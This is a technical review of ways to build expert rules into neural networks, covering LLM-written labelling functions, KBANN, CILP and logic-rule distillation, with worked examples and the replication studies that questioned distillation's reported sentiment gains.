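*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports average coverage of 98.9% on eleven text collections, compared with 78.6% to 95.1% for earlier automatic methods. The final networks' F1 also improved by 3% to 46%. However, some of the added functions are small classifiers that are trained on a few labelled examples and abstain when their confidence is low. They vote like labelling functions but contain no expert rule, so part of the extra coverage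 comes from ordinary learning.

A language model can also label every example itself. When Xu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on chemical–protein relations, a network trained on the model's labels scored 0.44, while one trained with labelling functions the model had written scored 0.60. On the fact-checking task, the scores were almost equal, at 0.85 and 0.84. Newer models may have narrowed the gap on the chemical task, but labelling functions still take far less time and money to run. The finished functions labelled 100,000 examples in about 17 seconds, while the cheapest language model in the comparison would have needed 22 hours and about $3.

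*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) applies the same idea to search engines. For each search topic, a language model writes programs that decide which documents are relevant. The programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it judged the documents one at a time, and writing them cost less than $0.50 per topic.

### When extra labels act as a constraint

Labels and constraints can have the same effect on training. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed what happens when one adds small random changes to the inputs but keeps the labels. Take a network with one input x, output y(x) and label t, and let the random change ξ have an average of zero and a variance of η². For small changes,

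y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″,

where y′ is the slope of the output and y″ its curvature. Averaging the squared error over ξ gives approximately

(y − t)² + η²(y′)² + η²(y − t)y″.

Here (y − t)² is the ordinary loss, and η²(y′)² penalizes outputs that change steeply with the input. The remaining term almost disappears at the optimum, because a flexible network with plenty of data predicts the average label for each input, so y − t averages close to zero. Training on noisy copies therefore produces nearly the same network as training on the original examples with a penalty on steepness.

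Leen (1995), in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, extended this result to any transformation that should leave the answer unchanged, such as moving a picture slightly to the left. If x* is the transformed copy of x and f is the network's output, the error on the copy is exactly

(t − f(x*))² = (t − f(x))² + (f(x*) − f(x))² − 2(t − f(x))(f(x*) − f(x)).

The middle term, (f(x*) − f(x))², is Abu-Mostafa's penalty for an invariance hint. It penalizes any difference between the two outputs and contains no label. Leen showed that the final product averages to zero if the network already gives equal outputs or if it predicts the average label for each input. If the transformations are small and the network is flexible enough, training on the labelled copies and training with the penalty then have approximately the same optimum. The penalty's weight equals the variance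 of the transformations.

A known relation between examples can supply ordinary training labels. If two answers must be equal and one is known, its label can be copied to the other example. Inequalities are less useful because they determine the second label only in some cases. A bank that refuses an applicant at one salary must refuse the same person at a lower salary, but an approval doesn't determine the decision at a lower salary. When outcomes depend partly on chance, even the first inference fails. A patient with high blood pressure may stay healthy while a similar patient with lower pressure falls ill, even though risk rises with pressure.

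### Where the equivalence breaks down

The equivalence between labelled copies and the penalty holds only for small transformations. Getting a strong penalty from labelled copies requires larger transformations, for which the approximation fails. Adding the penalty directly allows any weight without changing the size of the transformations.

The averages also require a lot of data. Suppose the label is 1 and the network outputs 0.8 for the original picture and 0.7 for the copy. The squared error on the copy is 0.09, of which 0.04 is the original error, 0.01 is the penalty for unequal outputs, and 0.04, four times the penalty, comes from the product that is supposed to disappear. That product cancels only on average over many examples with the same input and varying labels, and a hospital rarely has two identical patients. Leen also compared only the optimal weights, not the path that training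 takes towards them, so the two methods may produce different networks if training stops early.

Both methods can fail on inputs far from the training data. With a finite training set, Bishop's penalty adds up the slopes at the training examples, so it doesn't limit how steep the function may be elsewhere. Virtual examples can lie further from the data, but the property is checked only on the pairs that someone generates. Abu-Mostafa therefore recommended building a property into the network whenever possible, since this gives the full benefit of the hint.

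Labels are least suitable for relations between several outputs. Suppose a picture shows either a cat or a dog, but not both, and the network has a separate yes-or-no output for each. With no further information, the natural labels are 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", so training pushes both outputs towards 0.5. Two answers drawn independently with these probabilities break the rule half the time, since "both" and "neither" each have a probability of 0.25. A network that outputs 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog" satisfies the rule 98% of the time, yet its loss on these labels is about 2.31 per output, compared with 0.69 for a network that outputs 0.5 for each. Labelling whole combinations of outputs would preserve the relation, but twenty yes-or-no outputs have 1,048,576 combinations.

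## Rules translated into a starting network: KBANN

Neural network training usually starts from small random weights. Expert rules can supply a better starting point. KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) translates a set of these rules, called a domain theory, into a network whose units and links follow them, then trains the network as usual on labelled examples. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Training then changes those answers where the examples contradict them.

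Towell and Shavlik (1994) give a full account of the method in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. They credit the idea of building logic out of simple artificial neurons to McCulloch and Pitts, who described it in 1943. The new idea was to then train such a network, so that the rules only have to be approximately correct.

### From rules to a network

KBANN accepts only propositional rules, and no conclusion may depend on itself. An invented set of rules for prescribing an antibiotic could be:

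amoxicillin :- infection, not allergy

infection :- fever, earache

infection :- sore throat, positive swab

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and", so the first line recommends amoxicillin for a patient with an infection and no allergy. Two rules with the same conclusion are alternatives. If no rule proves a conclusion, KBANN treats it as false. The translation has seven steps:

1. Rewrite conclusions that have several rules. The two infection rules become "infection :- I1", "infection :- I2", "I1 :- fever, earache" and "I2 :- sore throat, positive swab".
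2. Turn the rules into a network. Each fact becomes an input unit, each intermediate conclusion a hidden unit (one between input and output), and each final conclusion an output unit. Each condition of a rule becomes a link with a large weight.
3. Number every unit by its level, which is the length of the longest path from an input to that unit. I1 and I2 are at level 1, "infection" is at level 2 and "amoxicillin" at level 3.
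4. Add extra hidden units if the user asks for them, to leave room for concepts that the rules lack.
5. Add inputs that the rules don't mention but an expert considers relevant, such as whether the patient smokes.
6. Add links with a weight of zero between all units at neighbouring levels that have no link yet. Smoking now has links to I1 and I2 but no effect on them.
7. Add a tiny random number to every weight and bias. Without this, units with identical links would receive identical gradients and could never become different.

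The rewriting in step 1 prevents false combinations. If a single "infection" unit had equal links from all four findings and activated when any two were present, it would also activate for fever with a sore throat, although no rule covers that pair.

The hidden units come mostly from the rules' intermediate conclusions. If a domain theory goes directly from facts to final conclusions, with one rule for each conclusion, the network has no hidden units unless the user adds some. Without hidden units, it can learn only a weighted sum of its inputs.

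### How the weights reproduce a rule

Every unit applies the logistic function to the weighted sum of its inputs minus a number called the bias:

activation = 1/(1 + e^(−(weighted sum − bias))).

KBANN gives each required condition a weight of ω and each forbidden condition a weight of −ω. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, which worked well in their trials. The bias is (P − ½)ω for an "and" rule with P required conditions and ω/2 for an "or" rule. A unit's activation is above 0.5 only if its weighted sum exceeds the bias.

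For example, the rule A :- B, C, D, not E has three conditions that must be true, so the bias is 2.5 × 4 = 10. If B, C and D are true and E is false, the weighted sum is 12. The net input, which is the sum minus the bias, is +2, and the activation is about 0.88. If D is false, the sum falls to 8, the net input is −2 and the activation is about 0.12. The result is the same if all four are true, because E subtracts 4. With two conditions unmet, the activation is only about 0.002.

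An "or" unit has a bias of 2, so its net input is 4 − 2 = +2 when one alternative is true and −2 when none is.

This translation is only approximate, because a true conclusion has an activation of 0.88 instead of 1. If another rule requires five such conclusions and all five are true, the weighted sum is 5 × 4 × 0.88 = 17.6. The bias is 18, so the unit's activation is only about 0.40, although its rule is satisfied. With ω = 10, the same unit would reach 0.99. Rules with many conditions or long chains of reasoning therefore need a larger ω, which makes the network harder to train.

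Formulas can also supply starting weights. The invented risk formula from the earlier sections already has the form of a network unit, with weights of 0.05 for age and 0.02 for blood pressure and a bias of 6. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) mentions two projects that turned mathematical equations into starting networks.

### Correcting confident mistakes

A network with small random weights usually starts with outputs near 0.5, whereas a KBANN network starts with outputs near 0 or 1, some of which are wrong. Suppose its output unit requires two conditions and an example meets neither. The net input is −6 and the activation *a* is about 0.0025. If the correct answer *d* is 1, training should raise this output a lot.

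Squared error, ½(d − a)², fails here because its gradient with respect to the net input is (a − d)·a(1 − a), and the factor a(1 − a) is tiny whenever the output is close to 0 or 1. In this example, the gradient has a size of about 0.0025, so the worst mistakes hardly change the weights. With cross-entropy, the factor cancels and the gradient is a − d, or about −0.9975, which is roughly 400 times as large. Towell and Shavlik therefore trained with cross-entropy, and found that it shortened training and improved accuracy on new examples.

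The factor a(1 − a) cancels only at the output unit. Passing back through a hidden unit still multiplies the error signal by this factor, which is about 0.1 for an activation of 0.88 and less than 0.01 for the activations that ω = 10 produces, so a larger ω shrinks the signal more.

One can also penalise the network for moving away from the rules. Towell and Shavlik suggest adding

λ · Σ (w − w₀)²/(1 + (w − w₀)²)

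to the loss, where w is a weight, w₀ is its starting value, the sum covers all weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight that moves by 1 adds λ/2, and one that moves by 3 adds 0.9λ. No weight can add more than λ, so a condition that is clearly wrong can disappear completely at a limited cost. The main purpose of this penalty is to keep the trained network readable, and Towell and Shavlik did not use it in their experiments.

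### Tests on DNA

The main tests came from molecular biology. A promoter is a short stretch of DNA in front of a gene, where a protein attaches to begin reading the gene. The promoter data contain 106 sequences, 53 of which are promoters. Each sequence is 57 letters long (A, C, G or T), and the network has four input units for each position, one per letter, or 228 in total.

The rules came from the biological literature. They require particular letters about 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene, where the protein makes contact, and a further pattern, called "conformation", that reflects the twist of the DNA. One rule requires the exact sequence TATAAT, but real promoters rarely match such patterns in full. If three letters each occurred in 85% of promoters and varied independently, all three would appear together in only about 61%. The rules alone label none of the 106 sequences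 as promoters, so they classify half of them correctly, which is no better than chance.

Such rules can still be a good starting point because small changes make them less strict. A unit for a rule with six required letters has a bias of 22. A sequence with five of the six letters reaches only 20 and fails. If training lowers the bias to 18, the rule requires only that at least five of the six letters be correct.

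Shavlik summarizes an early experiment in which each of the 106 sequences served once as the test case for a network trained on the other 105. KBANN made 4 errors, a standard network made 8, a biologist's hand-refined method made 12, and ID3, a program that learns decision trees, made 19. A later, larger study by Towell and Shavlik also found KBANN more accurate than all six methods that learned only from examples, and at least 5 percentage points more accurate than two systems that correct symbolic rules directly.

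The other task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out when it makes a protein. The dataset has 3,190 examples of 60 letters each, in three classes: the two kinds of boundary and "neither". The 23 rules classify 61% of the examples correctly, but most of these are in the "neither" class. The rules correctly identify 40% of one kind of boundary and only 3% of the other.

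On both tasks, the benefit of the rules depended heavily on the amount of training data. With few training examples, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of a standard network. With the largest training set, this advantage shrank to about 4 points on promoters and became a disadvantage of about 2 points on splice junctions. KBANN needed only about 15 promoter examples to come within 5 points of its final error rate, while the standard network needed more than 50. These results fit Shavlik's description of a domain theory as being "worth" some number of training examples.

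Towell and Shavlik offer two explanations for the loss on splice junctions. The rules were sparse and produced few useful hidden units. With plenty of data, the rules may also have kept the network from finding a very different and better solution. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) had already found evidence for the first explanation. They added hidden units that each took 20 neighbouring letters as input, and the network became more accurate.

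The standard networks in these comparisons were small, with a single layer of about two dozen hidden units. For a stronger comparison on three DNA tasks, Opitz and Shavlik, in *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, trained 20 standard networks with up to 100 hidden units and picked the best on held-out data, but KBANN still did much better. These results don't show how much the rules would help a modern network, especially one that had already learned from large amounts of unlabelled DNA.

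### Structure, starting weights or both

A KBANN network differs from a standard one in its structure and its starting weights. Towell and Shavlik tried to find out which produces the gain on promoters.

First they copied the units and links of each KBANN network but replaced all the weights and biases from the rules with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Over 110 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation (training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest, with a different tenth held out each time), these networks made more errors than KBANN and took longer to train. They also did slightly worse than standard networks, though this difference could have been due to chance. The structure taken from the rules is therefore not enough by itself to produce KBANN's results.

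They then tested whether the rules help by identifying the relevant inputs. They had no direct way to test this, so they took standard networks with one hidden layer and linked that layer only to the DNA positions and letters used in the rules. This left about a quarter of the usual links. They then restored the missing links at random, 5% at a time.

With only the links from the rules, the networks did worse than both KBANN and standard networks, so some of the information outside the rules must be useful. With 5% of the missing links restored, they did better than standard networks, and they stayed better until 80% were restored. The best result came at 15%, but it was significantly worse than KBANN's. Choosing the right inputs explains part of KBANN's advantage over standard networks.

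Towell and Shavlik conclude that KBANN needs both the structure and the starting weights. This makes sense because a hidden unit represents "the right letters at position −10" only if it is in the right place and its links start with the right weights. But they reached this conclusion by elimination. Neither experiment isolated the starting weights, since the second changed which links existed and left their values random.

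The result also suggests that the structure of a KBANN network, meaning its units and links, contains little usable knowledge without the weights on those links, which training changes.

### Wrong and missing rules

Towell and Shavlik tested how correct the rules have to be by damaging the promoter rules in several ways and comparing the resulting networks with a standard one.

| Damage to the rules | Effect on KBANN |
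|---|---|
| Reversing conditions ("must be T" becomes "must not be T") | Worse than a standard network at 30% |
| Deleting whole rules | Better than a standard network only up to about 10% |
| Adding irrelevant conditions | Still better with one false condition for every two original ones |
| Adding random rules | Little effect |

Shavlik adds that one can delete about 25% of the conditions before the benefit disappears.

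Unnecessary conditions do little harm because training can remove each one by shrinking a single weight. A missing condition is harder to recover because training has to find the right link among hundreds that start near zero. If a whole rule is missing, there may be no hidden unit that could represent it. The result for random rules is less informative than it looks because these rules had four conditions on average, so a typical one matched only one sequence in 256 and rarely had any effect. A false rule that applied to half of the sequences could do far more damage.

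Towell and Shavlik advise including any rule or condition that might be useful, but warn that "it is better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false". They also point out that KBANN works best with rules that are too strict, and that both sets of DNA rules were too strict. Nobody had chosen the rules for that reason, but the test results may still overstate how well KBANN works in general. Rules that are too permissive because they lack conditions would probably have helped less.

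Damaged rules can be worse than no rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used an artificial task with 432 examples and six features. The answer is "yes" if exactly two of the features have a particular value. They started networks from 15 corrupted versions of this rule, and in seven cases the network could not learn even its own training examples. Replacing one necessary condition with an unnecessary one was enough to cause this failure.

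A standard network with random weights reliably learned the same task from 47% of the examples. The network with bad rules got stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights from which every small change increases the loss. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that it would discard the rules and do about as well as a standard network.

### What remains of the rules after training

Before training, a KBANN network with a large enough ω follows its rules for every possible input, including patients or sequences unlike any in the data. The rules are then structure-level knowledge enforced by construction, but ordinary training does not ensure that the network keeps following them. A penalty in the loss, by contrast, acts throughout training but covers only sampled inputs.

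The amoxicillin example shows how a network can lose a rule during training. The output unit has a weight of 4 from "infection", a weight of −4 from "allergy" and a bias of 2, which is subtracted. For a patient with an infection and an allergy, the net input is 4 − 4 − 2 = −2, and the output is about 0.12. Suppose many patients in the records had an allergy noted by mistake and received amoxicillin safely. Training will weaken the allergy link. If its weight reaches −1, the net input for the same patient is 4 − 1 − 2 = +1 and the output is about 0.73, so the network recommends the drug. This change may be a sensible correction for errors in the records, or it may be dangerous.

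Training is more likely to preserve the rule if no patient in the data has an allergy. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, and the allergy input is 0 for every patient, so the allergy weight stays at −4. The network can still break the rule if training raises the weight from "infection" to 7, because the net input for a patient with both an infection and an allergy is then 7 − 4 − 2 = +1.

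Ordinary weight decay is another danger. If it shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, and the data keep the other weights where they are, the allergy link shrinks to about −1.5 after 1,000 steps. The network then recommends amoxicillin for allergic patients, although no example contradicted the rule. Shavlik therefore recommends letting weights decay towards their starting values instead of zero. The rules are still only a soft constraint.

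KBANN can protect a rule completely only if the user declares it "definitional", which freezes the weights and bias of the rule's unit and gives it no links beyond those in the rule. The splice-junction networks used this for definitions such as the three-letter sequences that mark where a cell stops building a protein. Freezing works well for definitions, but it protects only the rule's own unit, and training can still reduce the weight that later units give its output. Freezing the amoxicillin unit would protect the final answer, but training could then no longer correct how that answer follows from "infection" and "allergy". A later section describes other designs that keep a rule true while the rest of the network learns freely.

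### Reading rules out of a trained network

Training changes the rules. To recover the changed rules, Towell and Shavlik's method in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* turns each trained unit back into a rule of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". The method groups links with similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average and deletes the groups that cannot affect the result. It then retrains only the biases and writes out the rules.

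In one of their examples, a unit Z has a bias of 10.9 and seven links. The links from A, C and F have weights near 6.1, and the other four have weights near 1.1. If at most one of A, C and F is true, the sum is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the bias. If two or more are true, the sum is at least 12.2, which is above it. The four weak links never change whether the sum exceeds the bias, so the rule is "Z if at least two of A, C and F".

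An older approach searches for every combination of links that exceeds the bias, and the number of combinations can double with each additional link. In Towell and Shavlik's tests, a simplified version of this search produced over 300 rules for each DNA task. The new method produced about one rule per unit. On new promoter sequences, these rules were about as accurate as the network they were extracted from, which had some 3,000 links. On splice junctions, they were slightly more accurate than the network, probably because removing the weak links also removed some accidental patterns.

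The extracted promoter rules are also informative about biology. Many require only some of the letters that the original rules required, for example any three of five. The "conformation" rules disappeared, and EITHER, a system that corrects rules without a neural network, dropped them too. This suggests that this part of the biological theory matters less than its proponents thought.

The method assumes that each unit is nearly on or off and that it still means what it meant before training. Starting from rules makes both more likely, and the method was not suited to networks that started from random weights. The extracted rules gave the same answer as the network for 99% of the promoter training examples and 93% of the splice-junction ones. But on the examples the network got wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. Someone reading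 the rules to find the network's mistakes will therefore miss most of them.

### Adding rules that the experts left out

KBANN can change or delete rules but has trouble inventing new ones, because training adds no hidden units. Opitz and Shavlik demonstrated this with a small artificial domain theory from which they had removed one rule. They trained the network on every possible example, and it still could not learn the task completely. They also report, in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, that when rules are missing, training can corrupt others that were correct at the start.

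Their solution, TopGen, adds units where the network seems to need them. For every unit, it counts how often the unit seems to be wrongly on or wrongly off. If an "or" unit is wrongly off too often, TopGen gives it another alternative, a new hidden unit linked to all the inputs. If a unit is wrongly on too often, TopGen adds a condition to it. As *Data-Driven Theory Refinement Algorithms* explains, TopGen keeps a queue of candidate networks ordered by accuracy on held-out examples and always expands the best one.

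TopGen stopped improving after 10 to 30 networks. Opitz and Shavlik then built REGENT, which also combines parts of different networks and tries to keep each rule's units together. After 500 networks, which took about four days of processor time, its error rate was 12% to 33% below KBANN's on three DNA tasks. The rules still helped despite this long search. When REGENT started from random networks instead of ones based on the rules, its error rate rose from 4.2% to 5.1% on promoters and from 4.1% to 6.3% on splice junctions.

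### CILP and rules with variables

CILP, another system that turns rules into a starting network, uses only one hidden layer, however long the chains of reasoning are. *Fast relational learning using bottom clause propositionalization with artificial neural networks* (França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez, 2013) describes how each rule becomes one hidden unit, with links from its conditions and a link to its conclusion. If the conclusion of one rule is a condition of another, a link carries it from the output back to the input, and the network runs again.

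With the antibiotic rules, the first pass would establish "infection" and the second "amoxicillin". The passes continue until they produce no new conclusions. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) calls this result the least fixed point of the rules, the smallest set of conclusions that the rules support. CILP then trains the network on examples, which can change the rules, as it can in KBANN.

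Both systems handle only propositional rules. França and colleagues extended CILP to first-order data with CILP++, which collects the known facts connected with each example and replaces particular objects with variables. For a molecule, one result could be "contains an atom x, which is bonded to an atom y, which is oxygen". Each part of this description becomes a yes-or-no input. On seven datasets, CILP++ was about as accurate as Aleph, a program that learns first-order rules directly, and generally faster. CILP++ can produce a great many inputs, but on two of the datasets, removing over 90% of them reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

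Later work found limits to this approach. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), a survey, considers it efficient and well suited to neural networks, but notes that it seems to generate many irrelevant clauses. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) points out that CILP++ also cannot learn rules that refer to themselves, such as "x is an ancestor of z if x is a parent of y and y is an ancestor of z". *Neural Networks for Relational Data* (2019) compared an ordinary network trained on CILP++-style inputs with a network that worked directly with the relations between objects, and the relational network did better. It used the same weight for every grounding of a relation, so what it learned from one pair of objects also applied to all the others.

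## Rules passed on by a teacher: logic-rule distillation

A KBANN network is sure to follow its rules only before training. Logic-rule distillation keeps the rules outside the network and applies them throughout training. At each step, a formula shifts the network's predictions towards the rules, and the network trains to match both the shifted predictions and the true labels. The source of the shifted predictions is called the teacher, and the network is called the student. These terms come from model compression, where a small network learns to imitate a large, already trained one. In rule distillation, the teacher has no weights of its own and consists of the student's current prediction and the rules.

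### Posterior regularisation

The formula comes from posterior regularisation, a framework that Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) set out in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*. Their running example is a program that tags each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, trained with few or no labelled sentences. The rule that every sentence should contain a verb is awkward to build into their model, which chooses each tag based only on the previous one and so can't check for a verb elsewhere in the sentence.

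Posterior regularisation puts the constraint on the model's predictions instead. Let p be the model's probability distribution over all possible taggings of a sentence, and let Q be the set of distributions in which the expected number of verbs is at least 1. Training then maximises

(fit to the data) − min KL(q ‖ p) over all q in Q,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is zero if p already belongs to Q. Otherwise it measures the distance from p to the nearest distribution that does, which is the projection of p:

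q(y) = p(y)·e^(μ·v(y))/Z.

Here v(y) is the number of verbs in tagging y, Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and μ is just large enough to satisfy the constraint.

In an invented two-word sentence, the model gives the first word a 10% chance of being a verb and the second a 50% chance, independently, so the expected number of verbs is 0.6. The projection multiplies the odds of "verb" by the same factor for both words. A factor of 3 changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:3 for the first word and from 1:1 to 3:1 for the second. The probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75, which add up to exactly one expected verb. The constraint holds only on average, so the sentence still has a 19% chance of having no verb, down from 45%.

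Training alternates between projecting the model's predictions and adjusting its parameters to fit the projected ones. Ganchev and colleagues proved that this never lowers the objective, but warned that parameters that satisfy the constraint on the training sentences might not satisfy it on new ones. They found that projecting the predictions for new sentences too tends to improve results when the constraint makes sense for that data. This isn't always possible, since they trained one parser with the help of English translations, for example, but had no translations of the test sentences.

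### Building the teacher

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) combined this projection with distillation to train ordinary neural networks in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*. Each rule has a confidence λ and, for every possible answer y, a truth value r(y) between 0 and 1. They compute these values with soft logic, which has side effects discussed in a later section. "Not A" is 1 − A, and "A or B" is min(A + B, 1). "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is min(1 − A + B, 1). For "A and B" they use either max(A + B − 1, 0) or the average of A and B.

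The teacher is the distribution q that minimises

KL(q ‖ p) + C·Σ λ(1 − E[r]),

where p is the student's prediction, E[r] is the average truth value under q, C sets the overall strength of the rules, and the sum covers all groundings. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero gives

log q(y) = log p(y) − Σ Cλ(1 − r(y)) + constant,

and therefore

q(y) ∝ p(y)·exp(−Σ Cλ(1 − r(y))).

An answer that fully satisfies every rule keeps its weight, and all others lose some. With λ = ∞ the rule becomes a hard constraint, and any answer that breaks it gets a probability of zero. Computing the teacher takes little computation when the rules concern one prediction at a time. Here C and λ set the strength of the rules in advance, whereas the verb example required finding the right μ.

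### The "but" rule

The best-known application is sentiment analysis, where the network decides whether a sentence is positive or negative. In "A but B" sentences, the part after "but" usually determines the sentiment. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (Gupta, Robles-Kelly and Bouadjenek, 2020) gives the example "you can taste it, but there 's no fizz", which is negative because of the missing fizz.

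Let b be the network's probability that clause B is positive when it reads that clause alone. Hu and colleagues' rule averages the truth values of two statements, "if the sentence is positive, then B is positive" and "if B is positive, then the sentence is positive". For the answer "positive", the first statement has value b and the second has value 1, so the rule's value is (1 + b)/2. For "negative", the values are 1 and 1 − b, so the rule's value is (2 − b)/2.

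Suppose the network gives the whole sentence a 0.4 probability of being positive and clause B a probability of 0.8. The rule's value is then 0.9 for "positive" and 0.6 for "negative". With the published settings, C = 6 and λ = 1, the two answers get the weights

positive: 0.4 × e^(−6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.220
negative: 0.6 × e^(−6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.054.

The teacher's probability of "positive" is 0.220/(0.220 + 0.054), or about 0.80, so the rule has reversed the network's answer.

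In general, this rule multiplies the odds of "positive" by e^(6(b − 0.5)). The factor can't exceed e³, or about 20, so a sentence to which the network gives less than about a 5% probability of being positive stays negative no matter how positive clause B is. Hu and colleagues also mention a sharper version, with values of b and 1 − b, which raises this limit to about 400 and gives a teacher probability of 0.96 in the example. Chen and colleagues used the sharper values in their work on crowd workers' labels.

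The size of the shift depends only on the score for clause B, so the teacher shifts the sentence's probability even when the sentence and clause already agree. If the network gives both a probability of 0.8, the teacher still raises the sentence's probability to 0.96. If a student copied its teacher exactly while its score for clause B stayed at 0.8, its probability for the sentence would go from 0.4 to 0.80, then 0.96, then 0.99. Training on the true labels has to limit this drift. The teacher also relies on the student's score for clause B, so an error in that score shifts the prediction for the whole sentence in the wrong direction.

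### What the student learns from the teacher

The student's loss is

(1 − π)·ℓ(y, p) + π·ℓ(q, p),

where y is the true label and ℓ is cross-entropy. This has the same form as the loss with a risk score, so for each example it amounts to training on the single blended label (1 − π)y + πq. The difference is that q changes as the student learns.

The teacher is built from the student, so it is poor when the student is untrained, and π therefore starts at zero and grows. For sentiment, Hu and colleagues set π to 1 − 0.95^t after t passes through the data, which gives 0.40 after ten passes and 0.64 after twenty. For finding names in text, they used 1 − 0.9^t with a maximum of 0.9, because one of the rules was unreliable.

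Suppose the example sentence is positive and π is 0.4. The blended label is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, whereas ordinary training uses 1. The true label already contains everything the rule implies about this sentence, so blending in the teacher's answer only makes the label less definite.

In a sentence without "but", both answers satisfy the rule, so the teacher's prediction equals the student's and the second part of the loss has no gradient. The rule therefore changes the relative weight of different sentences. The gradient with respect to the network's net input is the prediction minus the blended label. The table shows this gradient when the network predicts 0.4 and π is 0.4.

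| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence without "but" | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| Sentence with "but", clause B 0.8 positive | −0.52 | 0.08 |

A "but" sentence that follows the rule counts for more than other sentences, and one that breaks it counts for less. This is a fairly weak way to teach a rule, and in the main sentiment dataset it affects only the 11.1% of training sentences and 3.5% of labelled phrases that have the form "A but B".

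After training, one can use the student alone or apply the projection again and use the teacher. The student is faster and works even when the rule cannot be evaluated. Using the teacher means checking each new sentence for "but" and, if the word is there, running the network again on the clause that follows.

### The original results

Hu and colleagues tested the "but" rule mainly on SST2, a set of film-review sentences with 6,920 for training and 1,821 for testing. They compared distillation with several other ways of using the same rule.

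| Use of the rule | Accuracy on SST2 |
|---|---|
| None | 87.2% |
| Only the clause after "but" as input | 87.3% |
| Penalty when the predictions for sentence and clause differ | 87.5% |
| Projection after ordinary training | 87.9% |
| Training the projected network directly | 88.3% |
| Copying that projected network into a new one | 87.9% |
| Rule distillation, student | 88.8% |
| Rule distillation, teacher | 89.3% |

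By these figures, most of the benefit comes from distillation. The student gained 1.6 points over the plain network, and the final projection added another 0.5. The gains were smaller on two other datasets. Accuracy on another set of film reviews rose from 81.3% to 81.6% for the student and 81.7% for the teacher, and accuracy on product reviews rose from 84.3% to 85.0% and 85.3%, respectively.

The teacher's lead over the plain network was larger with fewer labels: 2.6 points with 5% of the SST2 training sentences, 2.3 with 10% and 2.0 with 30%. Adding the remaining sentences without labels helped further, which makes sense because the teacher's output is most informative where there is no true label.

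The results looked different for finding names, a task in which the network tags each word as, for example, the beginning of a person's name or the inside of an organisation's name. Hu and colleagues used hard rules to exclude impossible sequences, such as the inside of an organisation's name directly after the beginning of a person's. They also used a soft rule that items in a list usually belong to the same category, so in "1. Juventus, 2. Barcelona" the second item is probably a football club, not a city.

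| Rules | Student F1 | Teacher F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.55 | – |
| Tag sequences | 89.80 | 91.11 |
| Tag sequences and lists | 89.93 | 91.18 |

Here the student kept only 0.38 points of the teacher's 1.63-point gain. Hu and colleagues explain that these rules connect several predictions, which the teacher makes jointly. The student chooses each tag largely independently of the others, so it has the same problem as the network with separate "cat" and "dog" outputs.

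A later comparison supports the same conclusion. *LogicMP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) put the same rules into a final layer that adjusts every set of predictions, and reached an F1 of 91.42, compared with 90.38 for penalising violations only during training. The layer scored only slightly higher than the 2016 teacher, but both clearly beat the methods that drop the rules after training.

### One hundred random starts

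The sentiment results didn't hold up as well. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) trained the plain network 100 times on the SST2 sentences, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. Accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%, so a difference of 1.6 points between two single runs could easily be luck.

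They then ran Hu and colleagues' published code with the original settings, again with 100 seeds, and averaged the results.

| Method | All test sentences | "But" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Distillation only | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Projection only | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Distillation and projection | 88.77% | 89.13% |

Distillation alone raises accuracy by about 0.3 points overall and 1.9 on "but" sentences. Projecting an ordinary network at test time raises it by about 1.1 points overall and 9.3 on "but" sentences. With projection, distillation adds almost nothing, and it slightly lowers accuracy on "but" sentences.

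Counting sentences also makes the original result look less plausible. SST2's test set has about 210 sentences with "but", and the plain network gets about 41 of them wrong. The student's gain of 1.6 points is 29 sentences, so if it had come only from sentences with "but", the rule would have had to correct about 70% of those mistakes. In the averaged results, distillation corrects about four of the 41. Projection corrects about 20, which is its entire gain because it leaves all other sentences unchanged.

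Krishna and colleagues also measured how far the networks' predictions on "but" sentences were from the projections of those predictions. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.27 for the plain network and 0.26 after distillation, so distillation had transferred hardly any of the rule into the student's weights.

Most later tests gave similar results. In *PERCY* (2023), Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly compared 40 sentiment classifiers, half of them trained with distillation. On SST2 sentences with a contrast such as "but", a network with standard word vectors was right 75.4% of the time without distillation and 74.3% with it. In the 2020 study by Gupta and colleagues, distillation raised accuracy on "but" sentences from 79.0% to 82.9%, but the study doesn't report an average over many seeds for SST2.

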